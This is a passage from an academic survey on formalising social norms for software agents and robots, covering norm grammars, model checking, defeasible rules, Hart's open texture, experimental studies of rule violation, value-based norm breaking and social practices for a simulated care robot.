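Frantz and Siddiki also make the "or else" a full statement. For example, organic farmers must comply with the regulations, or else certifiers must revoke their certification, or else the US Department of Agriculture may revoke the certifier's accreditation. This is close to how Oren and colleagues treat penalties as further norms, and it makes clear who has to act at each step. But neither version of the grammar has a separate slot for expiration, so a coder has to put "until the light turns green" with the other conditions. The grammar is a tool for analysing policies,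 where the exact moment a duty lapses matters less than it does in a running program.

Filling in the slots is harder when nobody has written the norm down. Watkins and Westphal studied ten groups that restore oak woodland around Chicago, interviewing 76 people and observing more than 50 meetings and workdays. The interviewees told anecdotes about how things get done, and parts of a single statement could be scattered over several interviews. The usual method of tagging passages with software failed, so the researchers reconstructed the statements by hand. On an initial subset, two researchers working separately agreed on 80 per cent of the statements, and they settled the rest by discussion. Watkins and Westphal regard this as strong agreement, but it also means trained readers of the same transcripts found somewhat different norms. Someone writing down a household's norms for a care robot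 would face the same task, probably without a second reader.

Written policies can also omit sanctions. Watkins and Westphal mention an earlier study of two pieces of US legislation. In that study, Basurto and colleagues recorded a sanction only where the text stated one, and they classified most of the provisions as norms rather than rules.

### What software can verify

Once norms are written in a formal language, software can check them. Alechina and colleagues review four kinds of check: whether the norms are consistent with one another, whether a system's possible behaviour violates them, whether an agent is violating them right now, and whether enforcing them would achieve what the designer wants.

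Norms are inconsistent if, for example, one requires a driver to load cargo at a spot where another forbids parking. A program can always determine whether the norms of an electronic institution, a software environment with explicit rules for its agents, are consistent if the institution deals with a finite number of things. An agent that faces inconsistent norms may look for a largest set of duties and goals that it can pursue together. In N2APL, a programming language that Alechina, Dastani and Logan published in 2012, this takes polynomial time under certain assumptions, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The agent only has to work out whether it can schedule its plans before their deadlines. This partly achieves the feasible deliberation that Alechina called for at Dagstuhl.

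A program can use model checking to find possible violations. It represents the system as a graph, with a point for every state and an arrow for every possible move, and tests whether the graph satisfies a formula. The time this takes depends on the formula's logic. For computation tree logic (CTL), which describes branching futures, the time is proportional to the size of the graph multiplied by the length of the formula. For linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single histories, it is also proportional to the size of the graph but grows exponentially with the length of the formula. Formulas for single norms tend to be short, so the size of the graph may be the bigger problem. For example, twenty traffic lights that can each be red or green have more than a million combined states.

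A run-time monitor follows one history as it unfolds, without using the graph. In a method by Bauer and colleagues, the monitor returns "satisfied" if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, "violated" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise, as for a driver still waiting at the line. The monitor reaches a verdict as early as possible, but its size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Modgil, Oren and Faci propose monitors that represent each norm as a separate network of transitions and receive reports from trusted observers.

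To check the effects of enforcement, the program modifies the model. If the system makes violations of a norm impossible, the program deletes every future that contains one. If the system only punishes violations, the program keeps those futures and marks them with the sanctions. A designer can then check whether any driver could cross on red without being fined. For conditional norms with deadlines, checking the effects of enforcement is PSPACE-complete. A program can do it with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, but all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

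Guido Governatori argued in 2015 that temporal logics cannot properly express real norms. In his example, nobody may collect personal information without a court's authorisation, but someone who does so can make up for it by destroying the information before accessing it. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless collecting personal information is permitted. When he translated these norms into linear temporal logic (LTL), the resulting formulas allowed a history in which someone collected medical information without authorisation.

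Alechina and colleagues blame the translation, which expressed "collecting is permitted" as "collecting will eventually happen". They write LTL formulas that correctly classify every possible history as fully compliant, compliant after making amends, or violating. To do so, they follow Governatori in replacing "unless collecting personal information is permitted" with "unless the court has authorised it". He had already sorted the example's possible situations into compliant and non-compliant ones. LTL can therefore describe which histories violate the norms, but someone must first determine what is permitted, which is harder when permissions depend on many other norms and their exceptions.

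## Can the exceptions to a norm be listed in advance?

The red-light norm, as written out for a program, requires every driver to stop, including one taking a heart-attack patient to hospital in an ambulance. The obvious fix is to add an exception for ambulances on emergency calls. Fire engines need the same exception, so the drafter extends it to all emergency vehicles. The rule still doesn't cover a private car carrying a man who is bleeding to death, a light that is stuck on red, or a police officer waving traffic through.

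Exceptions also need their own exceptions. An ambulance may pass a red light, but not while someone is on the crossing. Each clause adds new words to interpret. If the exception covers ambulances on an emergency call, somebody has to decide whether carrying a donor kidney counts. The drafter can never be sure that the list is complete.

### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why lists of exceptions stay incomplete. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discusses a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles and roller skates share only some of a car's features, so whoever applies the rule has to choose whether they are similar enough in the ways that matter. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of a rule its open texture. Guidelines for interpretation can reduce it but not remove it,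 because they are also general rules whose words need interpreting.

The term "open texture" comes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who applied it to language. Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, asks whether the law has an open texture beyond that of the language it is written in. Hart seems to say it does, since he thought that even a perfectly precise vocabulary would leave two problems. Drafters don't know every future combination of circumstances, and they haven't decided what they want in cases they never imagined. For example, people who ban cars from a park have chosen quiet over the convenience of motorists, but they have not chosen between quiet and a child's pleasure in an electric toy car.

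A drafter could define "vehicle" anyway, for example as anything with wheels and a motor. The rule would then be easy to apply, but it would also keep out motorised wheelchairs. Hart objects that such definitions settle future cases "in the dark". He accepted that drafters could provide for everything in advance if the world had a finite number of features and they knew all of them and every way they could combine. A designer may be in that position with a small software environment, but not with a robot that goes outdoors.

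Some norms need far fewer exceptions than others. Hart's example is the rule against killing, where few considerations, such as self-defence, outweigh the protection of life. Another example is the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Its few exceptions are easy to identify because it matters so much that everyone keeps to the same side. A rule can still exist when its list of exceptions is incomplete. As Hart writes, "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." For example, someone who has promised to visit a friend may break the promise to look after a person who is dangerously ill, but promises still bind people on other days.

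### Defeasible rules and specificity

In classical logic, a new fact never cancels a conclusion. If every driver at a red light must stop, then so must an ambulance driver, whatever else is true. A programmer could write all the exceptions into the condition, but then the program would have to establish that none of them applied before concluding that any driver must stop. With a defeasible rule, the program concludes from the red light alone that the driver must stop, and withdraws that conclusion if it learns of an exception.

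Exceptions can then be rules in their own right, which means that two rules may give opposite answers. Lawyers have an old maxim for this, *lex specialis*, by which the more specific rule wins. One rule is more specific than another if its condition implies the other's condition but not the other way round. Consider three rules:

1. If the light is red ($r$), the driver must stay behind the line.
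2. If the light is red and the driver is in an ambulance on an emergency call ($r \land e$), the driver may cross the line.
3. If, in addition, someone is on the crossing ($r \land e \land p$), the driver must stay behind the line.

$r$ is true whenever $r \land e$ is true, but $r$ can be true without $e$. Rule 2 is therefore more specific than rule 1, and the ambulance may go. Rule 3 is more specific than both, so the ambulance has to wait if someone is crossing.

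A fourth rule requires a driver to make way for an ambulance if it is behind them with its siren on ($s$). If a car is first at a red light with the ambulance right behind it, and the driver can make way only by crossing the line, rule 1 forbids crossing and rule 4 requires it. Drivers often meet a red light or an ambulance without the other, so neither condition implies the other and specificity can't settle the conflict.

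The drafter could rank one rule above the other, or write a fifth rule for a red light with an ambulance behind ($r \land s$). The fifth rule would override rules 1 and 4 because it is more specific than either. Either way, the drafter has to decide whether the car should move, because the principle doesn't settle it. Lawyers also use the maxims that a later law overrides an earlier one and that a higher authority's law overrides a lower one's, but these don't help when the same authority issued both rules on the same day.

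A longer list of rules has more pairs to check for conflicts. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs among $n$ rules, so 20 rules have 190. Most pairs will never conflict, but someone has to find those that do. Defeasible rules make it easy to add an exception without rewriting the original norm, but someone still has to think of the exception.

### Text and purpose

An "unless" clause can only make a norm narrower, so it can't help when the norm covers too little. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer distinguished two ways the text of a norm can fail to match its purpose. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, illustrate both with John, who bans shoes from his home to keep it clean. The ban is over-inclusive because it covers a friend who wants to try on a brand-new pair, and under-inclusive because it doesn't cover a friend who has just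 walked barefoot through mud. A red-light norm is over-inclusive at an empty junction at three in the morning, and an exception could deal with that case. It is under-inclusive when the light is green and a child has run onto the crossing, and protecting the child requires another norm.

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher who debated Hart in 1958, thought that nobody could apply even the rule against vehicles in the park without considering its purpose. He asked what Hart would say if local patriots wanted to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but as a memorial it endangers nobody, which raises the question of whether an action should count as breaking a rule if it does no harm to the rule's purpose. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) writes that Fuller took Hart to be claiming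 that the ordinary meaning of individual words fixes the clear cases, and offered the truck as a counterexample.

Struchiner and colleagues tested which view fits how people judge. In their first study, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who bans dogs after one of them has annoyed the customers, so they knew both the rule's text and its purpose. Each then judged four of eight cases. Nearly everyone thought a badly behaved dog broke the rule, and 90 per cent thought a quiet dog that could pass for a toy did too. Only 27 per cent thought a robot dog broke it, and 23 per cent thought a cat did, although participants rated both as more of a nuisance than the quiet dog.

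Participants were divided on the guide dog, with 48 per cent finding a violation. They gave the guide dog and the quiet dog almost the same ratings for being a dog and for being a nuisance, so neither the rule's text nor its stated purpose explains why their verdicts on the two were so different. They may have considered the dog owner's need for the guide dog, or known that businesses usually have to admit guide dogs. Either way, the exception comes from outside the rule, and a drafter who looked only at the rule and its purpose would have missed it.

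A second study used 200 volunteers and four rules: no shoes in the house, no vehicles in the park, no sleeping at the station and no phones in class. The researchers varied whether each action broke the rule's text and whether it defeated the rule's purpose. They then estimated how likely participants were to call it a violation:

| Type of case | Example under John's rule | Likelihood of "violation" |
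|---|---|---|
| Breaks the text and defeats the purpose | Dirty boots | 93% |
| Breaks the text only (over-inclusion) | Brand-new shoes | 62% |
| Defeats the purpose only (under-inclusion) | Muddy bare feet | 22% |
| Neither | Clean bare feet | 4% |

Text influenced participants' judgments more than purpose did, including among those with legal training. Part of this difference may be because the violations of purpose were milder. On a seven-point scale, the versions that broke the text raised ratings of textual violation by 3.64 points, while the versions that defeated the purpose raised ratings of purpose violation by only 1.55. The pattern also didn't hold for the park rule, apparently because most people didn't regard the toy car in the scenario as a vehicle.

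Purpose mattered more in a third study, which used 24 borderline cases, such as a driver who dictates a text message where texting at the wheel is banned. Separate groups judged whether the person broke the rule, whether they did what its text forbids, and whether they deserved moral blame. Across the cases, verdicts on the rule correlated about as strongly with blame (0.61) as with the text (0.55). Struchiner and colleagues conclude from the whole series that moral considerations have more influence on spontaneous judgements, and the text has more influence when people reason analytically. *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* also found a role for both. Its participants saw pairs of possible vehicles and chose the better example of a vehicle, the worse violation of a "no vehicles in the park" sign, or the bigger nuisance.

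### When people accept an exception

People can judge that an action breaks a rule without judging it wrong. A diner might say that the guide dog breaks the restaurant's rule and still want the waiter to let it in. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked when it is acceptable to break the norm against cutting in line. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. They randomly assigned each participant to stories set in a deli, a bathroom queue or an airport security queue, in which someone wanted to skip the line. The 25 stories included a customer who has dropped his soup spoon and wants another, a diabetic who urgently needs sugar, and a traveller whose flight leaves in 20 minutes.

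Participants answered yes or no to whether cutting in line was acceptable. They also rated how it would affect the person cutting, various people in the line and everyone in the line combined, and said how people would fare if everyone in the same situation cut. Half the participants gave their ratings before their yes-or-no answers and half gave them after. The order made no detectable difference to the yes-or-no answers in any of the stories.

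The share of people who approved of cutting in line varied by degrees from story to story. Awad and colleagues argue that people therefore weren't applying a rule against all cutting, which would have produced low approval in every story. Nor, they argue, were people making a single exception for anyone who isn't asking for the line's main service, such as the man with the spoon, because approval varied widely within each group of stories. But each person answered only yes or no, so the graded results measure disagreement between people. The same results would appear if each person followed a simple rule but the rules differed from person to person. A programmer who wants to encode the exceptions to this norm has to decide whose exceptions to use.

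Of all the ratings, participants' ratings of what would happen if everyone did the same correlated most strongly with their verdicts. A person can ask what would happen if everyone did the same even in a situation that no list mentions. If every customer who dropped a spoon went straight to the counter, the line would hardly slow down, but if everyone who wanted a sandwich did so, the line would stop working. The correlation doesn't prove that participants reasoned this way, since they may have rated the consequences as bad because they already disapproved of the act.

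*When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a line-cutting study with 403 participants that added a classroom to the three locations. Its stories differed in the length of the delay for everyone else, in the harm that waiting would do to the person who wanted to cut, and in whether cutting would defeat the line's function. Whether someone defeats the line's function depends partly on whether they have already waited and received what they waited for. A customer who queued for an apple and got a rotten one has waited without getting the benefit. These considerations are few enough to list, although the situations in which they matter may be too numerous.

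### Rules and standards

Lawmakers often leave the details of a norm for later. Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) defines a rule as a law whose content lawmakers set before people act, and a standard as one whose content a court sets afterwards. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), he separates this distinction from how detailed a law is. A table of speed limits for each kind of road, vehicle and weather is more complicated than a single limit for every road, but both are rules because drivers can look them up in advance.

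Kaplow argues that a rule usually costs more to create than a standard, because somebody has to work out the right answers beforehand. A standard usually costs more to apply, because everyone who wants to comply and every court that judges them has to work out what it requires. If a rule costs €100,000 more to write than a standard but saves €10 each time someone applies it, it pays for itself after 10,000 uses. A rule also makes people more likely to act as lawmakers intend, if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

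This suggests writing detailed rules for situations that occur constantly and leaving rare ones to a standard. Thousands of drivers stop at the same red light every day, but few of them find an ambulance stuck behind them. Hart describes two ways legal systems deal with what they can't settle in advance. A legislature may require an industry to charge a "fair rate" and let a regulator turn this into specific rules before anyone is punished. Or it may require people to take reasonable care and let the courts decide later whether they did, in which case people may learn what the standard required only after they have violated it. Stopping, looking and listening is usually reasonable because it takes so little effort, but Hart points out that the delay may do great harm when the car is taking a man who is bleeding to death to hospital.

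### Violating a norm for the sake of its values

An agent that can only follow rules cannot use a standard. In *When and How to Violate Norms*, Bench-Capon and Modgil argue that agents must be able to work out for themselves when to break a norm. In their view, neither regimentation nor enforcement is enough. Bollards that keep vehicles out of a park also keep out the ambulance when someone has a heart attack there, endangering the people they were meant to protect. Explicit rules can also be wrong for an unforeseen situation, and the threat of a sanction then discourages the agent from doing the right thing. Since no list of exceptions can be exhaustive, Bench-Capon and Modgil treat any departure from the main norm as a violation and ask when it is justified.

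Their solution is for agents to reason about the values that norms serve. The agent has a model of the states it could reach and the actions that lead to them, and each step in the model is labelled with the values it promotes or demotes. These labels provide arguments for and against each action. The agent decides which arguments prevail using a ranking of the values, such as safety above progress.

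Bench-Capon and Modgil apply this to the British norm of driving on the left, which is meant to promote both safety and progress. A stationary obstacle blocks the driver's lane, and the driver can still stop in time. The choice depends on whether another car is coming the other way:

| Driver's action | With an oncoming car | With no oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going, or only slow down | Hits the obstacle | Hits the obstacle |
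| Stop | Loses progress | Loses progress |
| Move into the right-hand lane | Risks a head-on collision | Loses nothing |
| Mount the pavement | May hit pedestrians | May hit pedestrians |

A driver who ranks safety above progress will stop, and so obey the norm, if a car is approaching. If no car is approaching, the driver can move to the right without putting anyone at risk. The driver can use the same reasoning to choose how to violate the norm, since driving on the pavement would also get past the obstacle but might injure somebody.

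The agent needs an acceptable ordering of values, and Bench-Capon and Modgil propose deriving one from court decisions and stories such as fables. They expect more than one ordering to be acceptable. In the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, the ant refuses to feed a grasshopper that sang all summer, which may express a preference for justice over mercy. In the parable of the prodigal son, the father puts mercy before justice. But some orderings are unacceptable, such as one that ranks a person's minor interests above other people's more important ones.

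This method handles unforeseen combinations of circumstances better than unforeseen kinds of circumstance. The driver's model records whether there is an obstacle or an oncoming car, whether each car can stop, and whether there has been a collision. It doesn't include ice or a passenger who is bleeding to death, so the agent can't take them into account. Bench-Capon and Modgil object to bollards because a situation may arise that the designer's model left out, but the same can happen to their own agent, which relies on a model that somebody had to write. Their driving example also doesn't show that exceptions can't be listed, since a drafter could easily add "unless the lane is blocked and nothing is coming".

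A more serious difficulty is that agents become less predictable. Drivers can pass one another at speed because each expects the other to stay on their own side. Moving out in front of an oncoming car works only if its driver stops, and Bench-Capon and Modgil acknowledge that this relies on the other driver being less reckless. If both drivers reason from values and each expects the other to give way, they may collide. Bench-Capon and Modgil also suggest that some diversity in agents' value orderings may be useful, but this would make agents even harder to predict.

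Struchiner and colleagues summarise the case for sticking to the text, which draws largely on Schauer. Decisions based on the text take less time and fewer resources. Judges who follow it may also do better overall than judges who look for the best answer to each case, because moral reasoning is complicated and judges who rely on it will make more mistakes. The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin argue that even angels, with their good intentions, would need definite rules unless they were also morally omniscient.

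The balance between values and predictability depends on how much other people rely on the norm. Nobody has to plan around whether a customer will fetch a new spoon, so an agent that misjudges such a case does little harm. Drivers do rely on one another, so there is reason to write down the exceptions to traffic norms as far as possible and to make them visible when someone uses them. An ambulance's siren and flashing lights warn other drivers that it may pass a red light, but they get no such warning from a self-driving car that crosses the line because it has weighed one value against another.

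## How does an agent act on a social practice?

A description of a social practice leaves much more open than a written norm, which specifies when it applies and what it requires, even if the drafter has missed some exceptions. An agent taking part in a practice has to recognise that the practice has begun, work out which parts it should perform, and fill in whatever the description omits.

Dignum and Dignum, in *Contextualized planning using social practices*, proposed putting practices at the centre of an agent's reasoning, instead of treating them as one more thing to allow for in a plan. The formal model that Dignum later built on this proposal divides the description of a practice into four blocks. For the family's drive to school, they contain entries like these:

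| Block | Contents | Drive to school |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Roles, actors, objects, what the objects can be used for, places, times | Parents, children and neighbours; three cars, bikes, school bags; between 8:00 and 8:30 |
| Meaning | Purpose, values, counts-as rules | The children get to school on time; cycling promotes concern for the environment; punctuality counts as respect for the teacher |
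| Expectations | Plan patterns, norms, strategies, start and end | Get ready, drive, park, let the children out; everyone wears a seatbelt; it starts after breakfast and takes about 20 minutes |
| Activities | Possible actions, required abilities | Driving, cycling, singing; a parent can drive and knows where to park |

In a social practice, a strategy is a condition paired with an action, as in Crawford and Ostrom's grammar. For example, once all the children are in the car, the parent drives off. The parent has no duty to do so, but all the participants believe it will happen.

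The entry on what objects can be used for, which Dignum calls their affordances, helps an agent improvise. If the father's car won't start, he can look for something else that can carry the children to school, such as the mother's car.

Dignum compares this with programming the same morning in 2APL, a language for BDI agents. Suppose that under the first rule, after a frosty night, the parent starts the car from an external power supply, puts the children in and drives. Under the second rule, the parent just puts the children in and drives. A 2APL agent tries its rules in order, so if it can't connect the power supply, it moves on to the second rule and loads the children into a car that won't start. The programmer can prevent this by restricting the second rule to mornings without frost, but then the agent has no plan left and the children stay at home.

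Dignum sees a problem in using one condition both to select a rule and to state what the plan needs in order to work. An agent with a practice first checks what situation it is in and then considers only the rules that suit that situation. He expects this to make deliberation more efficient too, but offers no measurements.

### Plan patterns

A plan pattern divides a practice into phases and defines each phase by its purpose. The basic expression is $\gamma\phi$, where $\phi$ is a state that the participants want to reach and $\gamma$ stands for any actions that lead to it. The programmer can combine phases in three ways:

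- $\gamma_1\phi_1;\gamma_2\phi_2$ means that the second phase follows the first.
- $\gamma_1\phi_1+\gamma_2\phi_2$ means that the participants go through one phase or the other.
- $\gamma_1\phi_1\,\&\,\gamma_2\phi_2$ means that the two phases run in parallel.

With one letter for each phase and its purpose, the drive to school has the pattern

$$R;((D;P;S)+N)$$

First, the children and their bags get ready ($R$). Then either the car reaches the school ($D$), the parent parks it in a safe place ($P$) and the children go in ($S$), or the children go to the neighbours, who take them to school ($N$). The pattern does not specify the route or which parent drives.

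An action can have effects that aren't part of its purpose. When a lecturer raises her hand to quieten the room, her hand also ends up in the air, but that isn't why she raised it. In Dignum's logic, an action has a purpose within a practice only if all the participants believe that whoever performs it wants to reach a particular state and thinks the action will achieve it. For the father's driving to have a purpose in this sense, the children in the car must also know why he is driving.

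Participants also use shared beliefs to move from one phase of the practice to the next. Once the children are ready, everyone believes that the drive comes next, so nobody has to announce it. This works only if they can all tell that the first phase is over.

The designer decides how much freedom a pattern leaves participants. A few long phases let them do largely as they like, while many short ones restrict them. If the pattern lists every action, the practice becomes a fixed protocol. Dignum considers this good enough for programs that serve one purpose in a stable environment, but thinks practices become worthwhile when the environment changes or people are involved.

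*Interactions as Social Practices* (Dignum, 2018) presents an earlier version of the language that also lets a phase repeat, so a lecture could alternate between talk and questions as often as needed.

Taken strictly, $\gamma\phi$ covers only actions after which $\phi$ is certain to hold. Few everyday actions meet this standard. For example, a car can break down on the way to school. Cranefield and Dignum use a looser reading, in which $\gamma$ only has to include actions that contribute to $\phi$.

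A designer can check a finished description of a practice before giving it to an agent. Dignum calls a practice feasible if at least one course of action leads from its start to its end, follows the plan pattern and contains only actions that some participant can perform. A stricter check is whether the participants can complete the practice without violating any of its norms. For example, if the parents could reach the school by 9:00 only by speeding, the drive to school would pass the first check but fail the second.

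### The care robot's morning

Cranefield and Dignum turned part of this structure into a working program for their care robot. They wrote it in Jason, a platform for programming BDI agents, and both the robot and the patient exist only in simulation. The robot has ready-made plans for three duties and tries the options for each one in a fixed order:

- To wake the patient, it talks to him, then shakes him, then opens the curtains and waits for the daylight to wake him.
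- To provide coffee, it uses the pod machine or, failing that, makes instant coffee, and then serves it.
- To stimulate him mentally, it plays Mozart, then reads the newspaper with him.

The patient is also a program. Talking doesn't wake him, shaking wakes him in a bad mood, and daylight wakes him in a good one. Once awake, he takes his pills, and he joins in when the robot starts reading the newspaper. He reads for 40 units of simulated time if he is in a good mood and 20 if he is in a bad one.

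In the pattern for the morning routine, waking comes first, coffee and pills follow in parallel, and mental stimulation comes last. In the program, each phase becomes a landmark, a state that the participants expect to reach. Each landmark also comes with an action that the participants expect to lead to it:

| Landmark | Comes after | Expected action |
|---|---|---|
| Patient awake | – | The robot opens the curtains |
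| Pills taken | Patient awake | The patient takes his pills |
| Coffee served | Patient awake | The robot makes pod coffee |
| Patient mentally stimulated | Pills taken and coffee served | The robot and the patient read the newspaper |

The order is only partial, since the pills can come before the coffee or after it.

An ordinary BDI agent pursues its goals without regard to any practice. Cranefield and Dignum therefore add a supervising plan that can override the robot's other plans. It works as follows:

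1. The program finds every practice whose conditions all hold and selects the first. The morning routine requires that the robot is at home, that the morning isn't over, and that there are coffee pods, a pod machine, pills and a newspaper subscription.
2. If the robot already intends to bring about one of the landmark states, the program suspends that intention. It also adds a temporary plan that suspends any new intention of the same kind. Otherwise the robot might shake the patient while it waited for the daylight to wake him.
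3. The program activates every landmark that has no predecessor, which here means only "patient awake".
4. If the expected action for an active landmark is the robot's, the program looks for a way to carry it out. If it is the patient's, the robot just watches for the result.
5. About every half second, the program checks whether the state described by an active landmark now holds. If it does, the landmark is complete, and the program treats any suspended intention to reach that state as fulfilled.
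6. The program activates each landmark whose predecessors are all complete and goes back to step 4. The practice ends when every landmark is complete.

If the conditions of the practice stop holding halfway through, the robot abandons the active landmarks and can resume the intentions it had suspended.

The search in step 4 lets the robot work from an incomplete description. The entry for coffee includes making it but not serving it. Since a BDI agent has only ready-made plans, the program searches them for one that ends with coffee served and includes making pod coffee. The first subgoal in the robot's plan for serving coffee is to have coffee made, and one of the plans for that subgoal uses the pod machine. The program follows this path, so the robot makes the coffee and then serves it. If the search finds nothing, the robot just performs the expected action.

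The search stops at a preset depth. At the top level, it checks whether the robot can use a plan in the present situation. It skips this check at lower levels, because the situation may have changed by the time the robot reaches them. The robot could therefore commit to making pod coffee without checking for pods. This isn't a problem here, because the practice applies only when there are pods in the house.

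### What the practice changes

With the practice, the robot behaves differently at three points, and the patient's mood and reading time differ too:

| | Without the practice | With the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Waking | Talks to the patient, then shakes him | Opens the curtains |
| Patient's mood | Bad | Good |
| Coffee | Pod coffee, at no set point in the morning | Pod coffee, once he is awake |
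| Mental stimulation | Plays Mozart to no effect, then reads the newspaper | Reads the newspaper |
| Patient's reading time | 20 time units | 40 time units |

Cranefield and Dignum wrote the effect of mood into the patient's program, so the doubled reading time is not a finding about people. The practice they wrote also included the successful way of waking him. The demonstration shows that, under the supervising plan, the robot finds the right plans and carries them out in the right order. Cranefield and Dignum leave to future work a systematic comparison of agents with and without practices, and the question of which kind is easier to design.

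A programmer could also have kept the patient in a good mood with a much simpler change, by putting opening the curtains at the top of the robot's list of ways to wake him. Cranefield and Dignum reply that adjusting each plan separately doesn't easily coordinate activities or adapt them to different contexts. For instance, the patient might want to get up at a particular time when his family is coming to visit, and enjoy the newspaper less if the robot wakes him at another time. This advantage is plausible, but the demonstration doesn't test it because it contains only one practice and one kind of morning.

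The improvement also comes from the part of the practice that most resembles a script. Shaking the patient would reach the landmark "patient awake" just as well as opening the curtains. The patient wakes in a good mood because the description specifies opening the curtains, even though plan patterns were meant to leave the choice of action open.

The order of the landmarks can be rigid too. A fixed script breaks down if the man asks for his newspaper before his coffee. The landmarks also put the coffee first, and the robot has no plan for a request to swap them. If he didn't take his pills, the last landmark would never become active, and the robot's own intention to stimulate him would stay suspended until the practice stopped applying at the end of the morning. Cranefield and Dignum describe strategies for incidents like a spilled cup of coffee, and the description of a practice could include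 one for forgotten pills, but the program encodes only conditions and landmarks. It also omits the norm about asking the man whether he wants coffee.

Several other limits follow from the code:

- When several practices are relevant, the program takes the first on its list, however badly it suits the situation. Dignum's logic does have a principle for such cases, by which the most specific context takes priority.
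- Each landmark can have only one expected action.
- A plan for one landmark may include a step that an earlier landmark has already achieved. The robot should then skip the step, but the program has no way of doing so.
- The robot can't learn a practice or notice that one has changed, so somebody has to write it down.

Dignum thinks social practices are fairly easy to write down. In his experience, a system's intended users can describe their practices precisely when asked, and a designer can also watch them or, in a formal organisation, read its documents. The study of Chicago's woodland volunteers gives some reason for doubt, because researchers had to piece single norms together from scattered anecdotes. One household's daily routine may be easier to describe than the rules of ten groups, but the man with the care robot might still forget to mention that he hates being shaken awake.

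### Other uses of practices

Researchers have also given social practices to planning systems. In a 2018 paper, Tim Miller, Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum used a planner that reasons about what each agent believes. According to Cranefield and Dignum, the practice helped the planner produce efficient and robust plans for cooperation. The planner handled only the immediate situation, whereas a care robot also has to charge its battery and vacuum the floor.

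Agnese Augello, Manuel Gentile and Frank Dignum used a social practice to organise conversations in an educational game. An expert system kept track of the overall pattern, and a chatbot handled what was said within each phase. As with the care robot, the order of the phases was fixed, but there was some freedom within them. Cranefield and Dignum note, however, that such applications are built around a particular dialogue.

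A hospital is a harder case because two practices for the same task can compete. In *Querying Social Practices in Hospital Context*, Larsen, Dignum and colleagues consider a man who arrives at an emergency ward with a severe headache. He isn't critically ill, but the doctor fears he may get worse and wants a second opinion from a specialist. A junior doctor files a formal request and waits for a specialist to become free. A senior doctor knows that some specialist is probably about to see a patient who is doing well, and phones that specialist. The man gets his second opinion at once, while the patient with the appointment has to wait.

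Larsen and colleagues write both approaches as a single plan pattern. The patient arrives, has a check-up, and then gets a second opinion either immediately or after somebody has scheduled it and he has waited. They add norms, such as a rule that forbids junior doctors to diagnose, and values, such as timeliness, which decreases when a patient stays in the ward for a long time. Hospital managers could then ask how long acute patients will wait on average, or what would happen if specialists always saw them first.

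Answering such questions requires a simulation, which Larsen and colleagues proposed but had not yet built. They expect its answers to be sufficiently accurate, but the answers would depend on how often doctors phone a colleague and how often a specialist has time to help, and a plan pattern includes neither number. The description already makes the disagreement visible, since a manager who sees only the official procedure would not know about the phone calls.

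Social simulation aims instead to explain or predict how groups behave. Mercuur (2021), in *Simulating Human Routines*, argues that existing agent models fail to capture three features of daily life: people act out of habit, their habits are connected through the day, and they use these connected habits as a blueprint for interacting with others. He cites reviews of research on transport, food and recycling, which consistently find a moderate to strong correlation between measures of habit and behaviour. These correlations are better evidence that routines matter than the robot demonstration is, but they don't favour one way of encoding routines over another.

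In an earlier model, Mercuur simulated policies to get people to eat less meat, such as opening new restaurants, extending menus and holding a vegetarian week. A vegetarian week at a place the agents already knew broke their habit of eating meat, and their new habit then influenced what their households ate. As with the robot's patient, these effects depend on how the programmer thinks habits work.

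Another of his simulations avoids this weakness by comparing two theories of habit. According to one, an old habit fades when a person stops acting on it; according to the other, it persists. Mercuur found that the theories should lead to different results when drivers have several alternatives to the car, such as a bicycle and a train, rather than just one. The simulation doesn't show which theory is right, but psychologists can use it to choose an experiment to test them.

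Work with physical robots has begun on a small scale. AI4Europe, a European platform for AI research, describes a project in which the universities of Umeå and Örebro used Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a simple scenario to find the practical obstacles to using social practices in robotics. A real robot has to recognise from its cameras and microphones that a landmark has been reached, whereas the simulated one could look up whether the patient was awake.

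Agents based on language models need similar comparisons. *LLM-enabled Social Agents* (2026), which concerns agents with detailed personas rather than practices, leaves evaluation to future research. It suggests comparing agents that have a rich persona with agents that have only a role label, and adding commitments, norms or models of relationships to see what each contributes. Researchers could test the care robot in the same way by running it with its original plans, with the curtains moved to the top of the list, with landmarks but no expected actions, and with the full practice. They would also need to vary the mornings and have people play the patient, including some who ask for the newspaper first.

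## How is an abstract norm connected to concrete facts?

The description of the care robot's morning mentions only things that a program can do or detect, such as opening the curtains. Laws and codes of conduct often use more abstract terms. Suppose a company forbids its recruitment program to discriminate by age. A programmer can write this as $F(\mathrm{discriminate}(x,y,\mathrm{age}))$, where $F$ means "forbidden", and have a monitor watch for the forbidden action. The monitor will never detect it, because the program has no action called "discriminate", only actions like ranking applications and sending invitations.

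In *From Abstract to Concrete Norms in Agent Institutions*, Grossi and Dignum use the same prohibition to argue that norms and procedures have different vocabularies. Lawmakers prefer general terms so that a law can cover many situations and stay the same for years. The people who run an institution need terms for things they can handle directly. Spanish law, for example, requires a living organ donor to consent before a transplant, while a hospital's procedures deal with forms and signatures. A counts-as rule connects the two by making the signing of form 32 count as consent to the donation. Grossi and Dignum call these translation rules.

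### What counts-as rules save

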